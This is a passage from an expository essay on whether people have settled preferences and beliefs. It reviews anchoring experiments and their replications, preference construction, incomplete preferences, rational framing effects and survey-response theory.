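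Ariely and colleagues explain both results with a version of the middle claim. They imagine a student whose number ends in 25 and who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one. Her values don't determine whether she should pay $25 for the average wine, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. This answer then guides her later ones. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so she names two prices above $25, with the higher one for the rare wine.

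A student might treat the number as a hint about what wine costs in shops. The researchers therefore tested something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After hearing 30 seconds of it, some of the 132 participants considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of various lengths. The average was about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, and the gap did not close over nine rounds. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds.

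In a version with longer sounds, the order of the questions strongly affected the answers. Participants who began with the 100-second sound asked for $3.78 for it and $7.15 for the 600-second one. Those who began with the 600-second sound asked for $5.16 for it and only $2.01 for the 100-second one. Each series of answers looked sensible by itself, and someone who saw only one might have concluded that the participants had a clear idea of what avoiding the noise was worth to them. People's consistency after the first question is therefore poor evidence that they had a preference before it.

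Participants in this experiment also ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, and neither the anchor nor the order of the sounds affected its rank. They seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was compared with other nuisances, but not how many dollars that was worth. Anchors also affected choices that didn't involve money. In another experiment, people chose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would put up with an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would put up with an average of 162 seconds.

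### How far the effect shrank

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the social security result. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran similar experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who got their random numbers from a computer. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, gave students in Amsterdam a bottle of wine and had them roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price. The students said whether they would sell the wine at that price, then named the lowest price they would accept.

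| Experiment | People | Highest fifth's average price divided by lowest fifth's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT, buying | 55 | 2.2 to 3.5 |
| UCLA, selling | 79 | 1.1 to 1.4 for five products, 3.1 for a calculator |
| UCLA, buying | 78 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Amsterdam, selling | 316 | 1.07 |

A ratio of 1 means no anchoring. At MIT, the correlation between the random number and the price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product. In the UCLA selling experiment it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and in the buying experiment it was close to zero throughout. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no anchoring when people priced lotteries. The Amsterdam experiment was the largest, but its die couldn't produce a price above €9.90 for wine that cost €6 or €7.50, so its anchors were less extreme than asking someone to consider paying $99.

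Maniadis, Tufano and List made a fourth attempt, repeating the experiment with the unpleasant noise. The high anchor raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect, and the increase was not statistically significant. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that this was not a failed replication, because the data were too noisy to rule out either no effect or an effect larger than the original. They added that Simonsohn reproduces the social security result in his classes every year, and that another team had reproduced it with real purchases. They also found that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the original results, given the pattern of significance levels in that paper.

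That last test can't rule out bad data, which has become a more serious concern with Ariely's work. In September 2026, a journal retracted his 2002 paper on deadlines after Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson found evidence of tampering in its data, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Ariely agreed that the data could not be trusted and said he wasn't sure how this had happened. It was his second retraction, and two more of his papers carry formal expressions of concern. The 2003 paper on arbitrary prices is not one of these four, but it still seems wise to give more weight to other teams' experiments than to its very large effects.

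Ioannidis and colleagues combined 19 sets of results from experiments with real payments. They found that plainly random anchors had no effect on the prices people gave, though only their own study and one by Fudenberg and colleagues used such anchors. Anchors that participants could have taken for useful information had a sizeable effect, which was stronger for unfamiliar experiences than for ordinary goods. A social security number may belong with the informative anchors, since about a third of participants in an earlier study said they had thought theirs was informative. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect across all kinds of judgment, but the effect was smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers and when participants had incentives.

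Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that people are gullible about numbers, and that a random figure doesn't simply stick in their minds. If so, the prices people gave for wine and keyboards are weak evidence about whether values are settled. A student who takes her number as a hint about the shop price could have a fixed wish not to overpay but be unsure what price would be too high. The noise experiment is better evidence for the middle claim, because a person who has just heard a noise can learn little from a suggested price about how much she dislikes it. But that evidence is limited, and the disagreement between choosing and pricing is much better established.

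### Can a question decide whether something is good or bad?

The middle claim allows a person's range of values for an experience to include zero, in which case they have no settled view on whether they would pay for it or need to be paid. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) looked for such a case in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*. They told 146 Berkeley students that Ariely, who was teaching their class, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. Half were asked whether they would pay $2 to attend, and half whether they would attend if paid $2. All were then told that the reading was free. Of those asked about paying, 35% wanted to go, compared with 8% of those asked about being paid.

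Students might have inferred from the question that the reading was worth paying for, so in a later experiment at MIT they first heard a minute of it. Both questions were printed on the same page, and each student answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number was odd or even. The gap was even wider: 49% of those asked about paying were willing to attend for free, compared with 9% of those asked about being paid.

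This is the closest these experiments come to supporting the strong claim, because the question seems to have changed the direction of people's attitudes as well as their strength. But the average MIT student still wanted compensation in both groups, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other, and hardly anyone thought the reading was worth much money. The results fit a range of attitudes from moderate dislike to slight liking, with the question determining where in that range people ended up. The experimenters deliberately chose an ambiguous event, and they accept that some experiences are unambiguously good or bad.

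Supporting the strong claim would require similar results where people's attitudes seem firm, such as persuading them to pay to hear the scream. Participants who heard it demanded more money to listen for longer, whatever anchor they had seen, which suggests a stable dislike. Chater can reply that people keep their answers consistent by remembering what they said before, and the prices they gave for the noise show how orderly such answers can look. But memory of earlier answers doesn't explain why nearly everyone thought they should be paid to hear the scream.

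### Preferences waiting to be found

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had exaggerated the role of construction. He proposed that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until people encounter the right object. For example, a man who has never ridden a motorcycle may already have a disposition to love it that no survey question created. Simonson suspected that many construction effects arise because people find absolute amounts and trade-offs hard to judge, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. The experiments on arbitrary prices fit this explanation well, since the prices people gave changed while their rankings mostly did not.

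One difficulty is that it's easy to credit someone with an inherent preference after the fact. If the man loves his first motorcycle ride, we can say he had the preference all along, and if he hates it, we can say he never did. Inexperience also can't be the whole explanation, because the students who heard the scream or a minute of poetry had already tried what they were valuing. It is also unclear whether a readiness to love motorcycles counts as a preference for them, because that depends on what it takes to have a preference.

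Plott, who had tried to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them, so their early answers are full of errors. This adds a period of learning to the weak claim. In its favour, two teams of economists eventually eliminated reversals in markets where people made repeated decisions, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

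But penalties for inconsistency may only teach people to be consistent. If people are discovering preferences they already have, similar groups who start from different anchors should end up with similar prices. Ariely and colleagues tested this in their 2003 paper by having groups of six to eight students bid in auctions to be paid for listening to the scream. The three lowest bidders heard it and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups that had started with an anchor of 10 cents did not approach those that had started with a dollar. Payments averaged 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups.

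Ioannidis and colleagues found something similar without any anchoring. After their participants traded wine with each other, the typical gap between a person's price and the group's original average shrank from €2.06 to €1.64. The traders may have been learning what the wine cost in shops, or conforming. Either way, their valuations moved towards other people's, which one would not expect if each person were uncovering a private valuation.

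Familiarity seems to make preferences more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare a man buying his first pushchair, who can't decide whether a heavy one is sturdier or just harder to steer, with a mother who has owned a heavy one and is certain she wants something lighter. They propose that people construct preferences when they are new to a product type and develop stable ones with experience. In their first study, 84 students learned about unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and reward. Some only read descriptions, others heard the noises, and others chose between them. Preferences became stable fastest among students who had to make hard choices, such as accepting a louder noise for a bigger reward. In two further studies, choosing, and choosing repeatedly, also made preferences more stable.

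If this is right, framing experiments about imaginary epidemics exaggerate how unsettled people's preferences are about their usual groceries. But we still wouldn't know whether the mother discovered that she had always cared about weight or came to care about it by pushing the heavy pushchair around. Either way, she has a settled preference now. The man buying his first pushchair may not have a settled preference yet, even if we can predict that he will in a year.

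Organisations that ask people for their values have to decide how to treat someone in his position. Economists have long used surveys to find out what people would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands, though few respondents have ever put a price on either. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose an improvement in air quality over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) therefore recommended that survey designers stop thinking of themselves as archaeologists uncovering a value and work more like architects, helping respondents build one they can defend. This approach makes sense if the middle claim is true, but if the weak claim is true, it risks replacing an answer that respondents could have reached for themselves.

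Needing such help is not necessarily a fault. In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) counts simple framing effects as irrational but argues that people often have good reason not to have a complete and stable ranking of everything they might want. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, goes further and suggests that people's goals may be too different to fit on a single scale, so even a perfect reasoner would have only a partial ranking.

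## Can a rational person have no preference between two options?

Standard theories of rational choice rule out partial rankings by assuming that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. McKenzie and colleagues argue that the case for description invariance depends on this assumption. If someone has a complete and consistent ranking, exact ties between complicated options will be rare, so one option will usually be best. If that person then chooses differently under two wordings that convey the same information, at least one of the choices must have been worse by their own values. If a person's preferences are incomplete, however, there may be no best option.

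Completeness is a very demanding requirement. It implies that a person has an exact price for every hat, preferring the hat to any smaller sum of money and any larger sum to the hat. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that people have such prices, and see no reason why they should. They hold that a theory of rational choice can't determine what people should value, or how precisely they should value it.

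### Telling a gap from a tie

Someone who says "I don't mind which" may be indifferent or may have no ranking. The usual way to tell these apart is the small-improvement test. Consider again the woman choosing between a flat near her sister and a flat by the sea, and suppose the landlord of the seaside flat takes £10 a month off the rent. If she considered the flats equally good before, she should now prefer the seaside one. If she notices the £10 and would like to have it, but still can't rank the flats, she was not indifferent between them.

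The test assumes that the rest of her preferences are consistent. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the test is one of three such arguments and work out which rationality conditions each needs to reveal an incomplete ranking. Someone who doesn't care about £10 would also fail to switch, so her failure to switch would tell us little about how she ranks the flats.

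*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could express indifference by selecting several options from the same menu, which most framing experiments don't allow. Some participants had to choose, while others could decline to.

### An example with numbers

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate a gap with options that have scores on two attributes. For the flats, these could be location and size. Suppose the woman thinks one point of location is worth between two and three points of size, and her values are no more exact than that. The table shows each flat's total when location counts double, two and a half times, or triple.

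| Flat (location, size) | Double | Two and a half | Triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 5) | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| (4, 7.6) | 15.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

The (5, 5) flat scores higher than the (4, 6) flat at every weight she accepts, so she definitely prefers it. It scores lower than the (4, 7.5) flat if location counts twice as much as size, but higher if location counts three times as much. Her values don't favour one of these weights over the other, so she has no ranking of the two flats. She would still have none if the size score rose from 7.5 to 7.6. Her brother, who gives location exactly two and a half times the weight of size, is indifferent between (5, 5) and (4, 7.5), so the same increase would make him prefer the larger flat.

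Suppose the woman takes the (5, 5) flat when the agent describes the two in one way and the (4, 7.5) flat when he describes them in a different but equivalent way. She has violated description invariance, but there is no flat she ought to have chosen instead, because neither is worse by her values. McKenzie and colleagues therefore deny that either choice is an error. But they grant that she had no settled preference between these two flats and deny only that this is a fault, so their defence doesn't save the claim that people have determinate preferences.

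### How harmless choices can add up to a loss

She can still end up worse off if she chooses more than once. Say she has the (4, 7.6) flat. Under one description she swaps it for the (5, 5) flat, and under another she swaps that for the (4, 7.5) flat. She never accepted anything worse than what she had at the time, but her final flat is slightly smaller than her original one and no better placed. Someone who controlled the descriptions could do this to her repeatedly. Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles also involved choices that were each reasonable but costly in combination.

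Mandler's simple remedy, in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025), is to keep what you have unless someone offers you something unambiguously better. The woman would then have stayed in her first flat. Mandler concludes that people can always violate completeness without making themselves worse off. He adds that whether preferences are complete depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferences are judgments about one's own welfare, they can have gaps. If a preference is whatever a person chooses, there are no gaps, but the choices can go round in a circle, as hers nearly did.

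*Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) proposes dividing the theory of rational choice into preference theory, which covers how a person's values rank the options, and implementation theory, which covers how to choose when those values don't determine the choice. One sensible policy is Mandler's caution about swapping. Another is to make the first choice arbitrarily and then treat it as a precedent, as the students did when they named orderly prices for wine after an arbitrary start. Having swapped (4, 7.6) for (5, 5), the woman would have to refuse (4, 7.5), because it is worse than the option she has already given up.

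Under either policy, what a person should choose now can depend on what they chose before. This makes some sense of behaviour that economists usually call irrational, such as caring about money already spent. Suppose a man can't rank joining a tennis club for $300 against keeping the money, and he joins. If he then stays at home although nothing else has changed, he ends up with neither the tennis nor the $300, an outcome he avoids by sticking to his decision.

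The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* tests the policies in simulations. Each trader held two goods with two attributes, and preferred one good to another only if it scored higher on both. Over 50 rounds, pairs of traders received identical offers but followed different policies when an offer was neither better nor worse than what they held. Each comparison used a million runs.

Traders who decided these cases at random often ended up with definitely worse goods than traders who followed precedents or kept the status quo. Following precedents did better than keeping the status quo in 0.34% of runs and never did worse. But when traders had a 1% chance per round of forgetting each precedent, keeping the status quo sometimes did better, and at 10% its advantage was much larger. For people with ordinary memories, keeping the status quo is probably safer. The simulations also show that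 a person with gaps in their ranking isn't free to let the wording of each choice decide. If the wording changes between decisions and is unrelated to earlier choices, following it is much like choosing at random.

### Do people have such gaps?

Sher and colleagues also looked for gaps in people's valuations of a university mug. They were interested in the endowment effect, in which people ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. The usual explanation is that giving up an object feels like a loss. If so, the effect should disappear when nobody owns the object. They asked 470 students one of four questions, and analysed 464 of the answers:

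| Sentence to complete | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| I would sell the mug for any amount above... | $11.23 |
| I would buy the mug for any amount below... | $7.02 |
| I would take the money over the mug for any amount above... | $9.50 |
| I would take the mug over the money for any amount below... | $7.36 |

Nobody owned a mug in the last two versions. If each student had one exact value for the mug, both groups should have given about the same average, but their averages were $2.14 apart, about half the gap between sellers and buyers. Sher and colleagues explain both gaps by people's reluctance to commit themselves when their values don't determine an answer. The experiment copies one by Bonini and colleagues (1999), in which Italian participants put the shortest "tall" man at 181.5 cm on average and the tallest "not tall" man at 160.5 cm. They apparently preferred to say nothing about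 men in between.

This is good evidence that people avoid committing themselves in a middle range, but it doesn't show why. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish between having values that determine no best option and having values that do determine one but being unable to work out which it is. A student in the second position might have an exact value for the mug but answer cautiously because she is unsure what it is. Her preference would then be determinate but hard to find, and the averages would look the same in both cases.

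### Imprecise values and conflicting values

In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* (2022), Sher and McKenzie trace gaps in rankings to two sources. One is imprecision, as with the flats, or with a mug that someone values at between $5 and $10 but can't value more exactly. The other is conflict, which they illustrate with the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's account of a young man torn between staying at home to support his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. His values are firm, and he clearly has a duty as a son to stay and a duty as a citizen to go, but he has no principle for deciding between them.

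Sartre's student would remain torn if his chance of reaching the front rose slightly, just as a small improvement doesn't settle the choice for the woman with the flats. But the two kinds of gap call for different responses. Where values are merely imprecise, nothing more can be said for either option, and tossing a coin is fine. Sher and McKenzie regard a framing effect in a single choice of this kind as neither good nor bad. The student, however, has weighty reasons on both sides, and tossing a coin would seem like a refusal to think about them. He needs to look at his situation first as a son and then as a citizen, and different descriptions may help him do that.

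In their experiment on the disease problem, McKenzie and colleagues gave participants roughly this argument. One reasonable goal is to guarantee that some people survive, which favours the sure option. Another is to create a chance that everyone does, which favours the gamble. A person with both goals and no rule for trading them off could follow the first when the outcomes are described as people saved and the second when they are described as people dying. This is possible, but both goals are visible in both versions of the problem, so we would still need to explain why "saved" would bring the guarantee to mind and "die" the chance of rescuing everyone. McKenzie and colleagues accept that it would take much more work to show that any particular framing effect comes from this flexibility.

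There is also no accepted theory of how someone like Sartre's student should decide. Sher and McKenzie point out that the leading formal models don't address the question, because they start from preferences that already combine all of a person's values.

### Valuing one outcome in two ways

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in his book *Frame It Again* (2020) and his article *Rational framing effects* (2022), where he claims that a rational person can value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same outcome. He doesn't base this on the Asian disease problem, because he thinks people in such experiments usually don't realize that the options are equivalent and give up their conflicting preferences when told.

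His main example comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy when the wind drops, and a prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will let the ships sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon has two preferences:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

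Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing the fleet, and failing the fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If we replace both descriptions of that act with "Iphigenia's death", he prefers her death to failing the fleet and failing the fleet to her death, which is a contradiction. Bermúdez avoids it by saying that people have preferences only over outcomes framed in a certain way, never over bare outcomes. He calls Agamemnon's preferences quasi-cyclical because they would form a cycle if the framing were removed.

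Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational because some reasons are hard to see outside a particular frame. A father who thinks only of the goddess's command overlooks what he owes his child, just as he would overlook the fleet if he thought only of the child. Someone trying to weigh the whole situation fairly has to use both frames, and may respond differently in each.

Fisher replies in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) that Agamemnon's knowledge undermines this defence. Agamemnon knows that both descriptions fit one outcome, neutrally understood, so there is no good ground for restricting his preferences to the framed versions. He can ask whether Iphigenia's death, however described, is better or worse than abandoning the expedition. In Aeschylus he seems to ask this: "Pain both ways and what is worse?"

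In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022), Lau proposes that preferences that seem quasi-cyclical hold only when other things are equal. Agamemnon has two such preferences. He would rather obey a goddess than fail his fleet, and he would rather fail his fleet than kill his daughter. These preferences are consistent, but they conflict at Aulis because other things aren't equal there, and neither settles what he should do.

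Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, objects that preferences are supposed to guide action, so someone who deliberately and voluntarily does one thing instead of another doesn't prefer the other. But on Bermúdez's account, whatever Agamemnon did, he would prefer the alternative under some description. Dohrn also discusses Bermúdez's example of Macbeth, who murders King Duncan to take his throne. Macbeth's action is evidence that he preferred the murder. Dohrn asks why we should say that he also preferred to spare Duncan, rather than that he wished he could. Bermúdez cites Macbeth's later remorse, but a lasting wish or a change of preference would explain that equally well.

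Bermúdez, whom Dohrn quotes, answers that a person can't always turn reasons that depend on a frame into a preference that doesn't, because those reasons lose their force when the person steps back from the frame. Dohrn replies that this may only mean that some reasons can't influence a person's overall preference, so it doesn't show that preferences have frames built into them.

If Agamemnon steps back and finds that he can't rank the two courses, the simplest description is that he has no overall preference between them. Sher and McKenzie recommend this reading, and treat Bermúdez's cases as conflicts of value that leave a gap in the ranking. Pettigrew also rejects quasi-cyclical preferences in *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022). He gives one account of preferences as judgments of what is better and another of preferences as dispositions to act. Dohrn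 summarises these accounts as the views that neither option is better outright, or that the person shifts from one ordinary set of preferences to another. These readings capture Agamemnon's predicament without implying that he prefers each course to the other.

### How finely should we divide outcomes?

Lau also points out that if a frame is part of what a person chooses, Bermúdez's view doesn't conflict with invariance. "Following Artemis's will" and "murdering his daughter" would count as two outcomes, and nobody has to value two outcomes equally. But then a person could explain away any reversal by insisting that 200 people saved is one outcome and 400 people dead is another, so invariance would forbid nothing.

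The philosopher John Broome set out the general form of this worry in a 1993 essay, "Can a Humean Be Moderate?". His character Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice denies that these preferences are circular. He says staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains but respectable if he has turned down Rome, so the two ways of staying at home are different options. Broome argues that if people may count one outcome as two whenever they like, rules of consistency exclude nothing. For the rules to exclude anything, we have to say which differences could justify a preference, and we can't work that out from consistency alone.

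Fisher is fairly strict about when a person can rationally treat two descriptions of the same thing differently. In her example, a history student who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man can judge their speeches separately, but someone who knows this has no reason to. She also thinks Bermúdez has less need to relax invariance than he supposes. He wants to relax it partly to bring the theory of rationality closer to how people behave, and her refined principle may already do that.

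Bermúdez's own limits are looser. In a passage of his book that Dohrn quotes, he requires a person's frames to be consistent with each other and free of false beliefs. "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" easily meet both requirements. In his article, he adds that the situation must be too complex to bring under a single value. A shopper who knows that 85% lean and 15% fat are the same, but rates the leanness of the beef differently under each label, would still count as irrational, since leanness is one simple quantity. It is much less clear that anyone in the disease problem would. So his version of invariance still rules out some framing effects, but not in the complicated cases where people most disagree about invariance.

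Broome's question also helps with Bermúdez's more everyday example, self-control. A woman who has resolved to exercise wants another hour in bed more than she wants to be fit, but less than she wants to have resisted temptation. Bermúdez treats being fit and having resisted as two frames for one outcome. Reframing can help people hold out. In an experiment he cites, Mischel and Baker (1975) offered children a larger reward for waiting. Children who thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and pretzels as little brown logs waited about 13 minutes on average, while those who thought about how the treats tasted waited about 5. But having resisted temptation is a real feature of what the woman achieves, and she could reasonably care about it. Someone who got equally fit without being tempted wouldn't have it. She seems to be noticing another feature of the outcome, which is compatible with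 invariance.

### Where preferences remain settled

Defending framing effects by appeal to incomplete preferences concedes part of the case against determinate attitudes, because there was no fact about which option the person preferred when the pair fell in a gap. But the person still has definite preferences outside the gaps. The woman with the flats has no ranking of (5, 5) against a flat with a location score of 4 and a size score between 7 and 8. If the size score is below 7, she definitely prefers the (5, 5) flat, and if it is above 8, she definitely prefers the other. Someone who values a hat at between $10 and $20 would certainly take $30 for it and refuse $5. Sartre's student presumably ranks both of his options above informing for the occupiers.

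The defence therefore applies to only some reversals. It doesn't apply to people who chose the worse marble lottery, since its defects were obvious to everyone who saw the lotteries set out plainly. It may well apply to the disease problem, where both programmes have the same expected result. But if the sure option saved 500 of the 600 people, someone who cared about saving lives should choose it under either wording, and switching would be a mistake.

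People who switch between closely matched options may also have a slight preference that the wording overcomes. A small improvement to one option could help to distinguish them from people with no preference. An experimenter could keep the wording fixed and have the programme that a participant rejected save a few more lives. Someone who only slightly preferred the other programme should then switch, but someone who ranked neither above the other would have no more reason to switch than before.

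## Do framing effects reach beliefs as well as preferences?

The appeal to incomplete preferences doesn't carry over easily to beliefs. A woman may reasonably leave two flats unranked because her values don't settle which is better, but her values have no bearing on whether a student is majoring in economics. If wording changes people's answers to factual questions like that, those answers need a different defence. The ratings of beef and basketball players discussed earlier express both beliefs and how much people like something, so judgments of probability are a cleaner test.

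### Probabilities attached to descriptions

In probability theory, an event has the same probability whatever anyone calls it. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler gave up this assumption as an account of how people actually judge. In *Support Theory* (1994), they proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they called hypotheses. Each hypothesis A has a degree of support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is:

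P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

According to the theory, unpacking an event, or spelling out the ways it could happen, never lowers its support and often raises it. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which describe the same event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone judging how a person died assigns a support of 8 to accident and 2 to homicide. They then judge the probability of homicide to be 20%. If the longer description reminds them of crimes of passion and raises homicide's support to 3, the probability becomes 27% (3 ÷ 11), although they have learned nothing about the death.

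Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Given one course a student had taken, participants judged the probability of each major in separate questions, scattered among others. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but only 7 participants had totals of 100% or less.

The theory's explanation is that people judging economics compare it with "not economics", and give that vague description less support than they would give the other three majors separately. If each major has a support of 1 and people count only half the support for the three majors in "not economics", they judge economics 40% likely (1 ÷ (1 + 1.5)). Doing the same for each major gives a total of 160%. Totals were also higher when the course was typical of social science, such as statistics, than when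 it was something like French literature. On average, people judged all four majors more probable when the course suited all four, though it shouldn't have had that effect.

These answers can't be direct reports of one stored set of probabilities that obeys the usual rules. They could still reflect something stable, since a participant may have a steady impression of how well a statistics course fits each subject but be poor at turning it into a percentage.

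Unpacking can also lower a judgment, which support theory rules out. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Separate groups judged differently worded versions of the same possibility. The averages cover the seven items that the researchers analysed:

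| What the question mentioned | Example | Average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the category | Sarah hates some types of pets | 56.2% |
| A typical instance | Sarah hates tarantulas or some other types of pets | 57.3% |
| An untypical instance | Sarah hates horses or some other types of pets | 44.6% |

All three examples are true exactly when Sarah hates some type of pet. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people read "some types of pets" narrowly, as the pets a child might plausibly hate, so naming horses adds an unlikely case to what they are judging. Just having horses in mind wasn't enough to lower judgments. Participants who memorised a list of words that included the untypical instances, then answered the plain question, gave an average of 55.0%. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004)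 again found that untypical instances lowered judgments and typical ones made no difference. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found in six studies that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, partly because a longer description is harder to take in.

So support theory is wrong about the direction of some effects, but these experiments strengthen its main idea, that people judge descriptions. One could object that a question about horses suggests an unusual sense of "pets", so participants would again be inferring something from the speaker's wording. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reply that every version stated the alternative, here that Sarah loves all pets, so participants knew what was being compared. That makes the objection less plausible but doesn't quite rule it out.

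The experiments are good evidence that people lack precise probabilities for unfamiliar events, but much weaker evidence that they have no beliefs about Sarah at all. People are unlikely to have an exact figure ready for a stranger's feelings about pets, but a determinate belief needs only a rough strength, and both 56% and 45% could be attempts to express "about even".

### Forbidding and not allowing

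Opinions about what a government should do are partly beliefs and partly preferences, and surveys have recorded wording effects on them for over eighty years. In the 1941 experiment described earlier, more people would not allow speeches against democracy than would forbid them. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (*Lack of replication or generalization?*, 2022) count this among the more robust wording effects because the Many Labs teams found it in samples from ten countries.

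The effect isn't universal, though. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, cites two results from the 1989 American General Social Survey. In one, 19% of respondents wanted the law to forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% did not want the law to allow them. In the other, 34% would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and 35% would not allow it.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* reports experiments in which respondents had similar attitudes under both wordings but translated them into answers differently. A man who is mildly against such speeches may say no when asked whether the government should allow them, because yes sounds like approval, and also say no when asked whether it should forbid them, because a ban sounds harsh. He has one settled opinion that neither yes nor no expresses well, even though his answers seem to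 conflict. If most respondents are like him, the asymmetry comes from the answer options and hardly bears on whether people have determinate opinions.

### Answers drawn from mixed considerations

A more serious problem is that people's answers change even when the wording stays the same. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, cite a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in January and June 1980. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Most of the others moved to or from a middle position or "unsure". Thirteen percent changed sides on whether to cooperate with Russia or be tougher, and 10% changed sides on whether to cut government services.

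Political scientists had two explanations for this. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. Others, including Christopher Achen, argued that people have stable "true attitudes" which vague survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman reject both. They think most people have too many opinions on an issue, and that these conflict. Their theory consists of three axioms about considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue:

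- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
- They answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient to them at the time.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, but recently used ones are somewhat more likely to.

One of their respondents, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher had answered the same question as though it were about different things.

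Here is an invented example of how the axioms work. Ana has ten considerations about public spending, six in favour of more and four against. When asked, she goes by whichever one comes to mind, and each is equally likely to do so. She will favour more spending 60% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), even though her considerations haven't changed between them. Suppose a new wording makes each opposing consideration twice as likely to come to mind as each supporting one. The chance that she favours more spending falls to 43% (6 ÷ 14), so she now usually opposes it, although she has no new considerations.

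In a 1974 experiment, 65.8% of Americans said that an opponent of religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town, and 71.7% agreed when the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated this with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra words raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They conclude that the effect appears only where people especially value freedom, which makes sense if the word "freedom" calls up a consideration that people already have.

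The order of questions can also change people's answers. In a well-known Cold War survey, 37% of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the country, but 73% said so if they had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. According to Silber and colleagues, this effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the Many Labs samples, although it was clear when the samples were combined.

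To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman had interviewers ask people in 1987 what was going through their minds as they answered questions on jobs, government services and aid to black Americans. Between 36% and 48% of those asked just after answering showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue. This rose to about 75% among those prompted to think about both sides before answering. The balance of people's remarks also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when the remarks came after the answer and 0.4 when they came before. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that difference to coding errors, but people who have just answered may also look for reasons to justify what they said, so the lower figure is safer.

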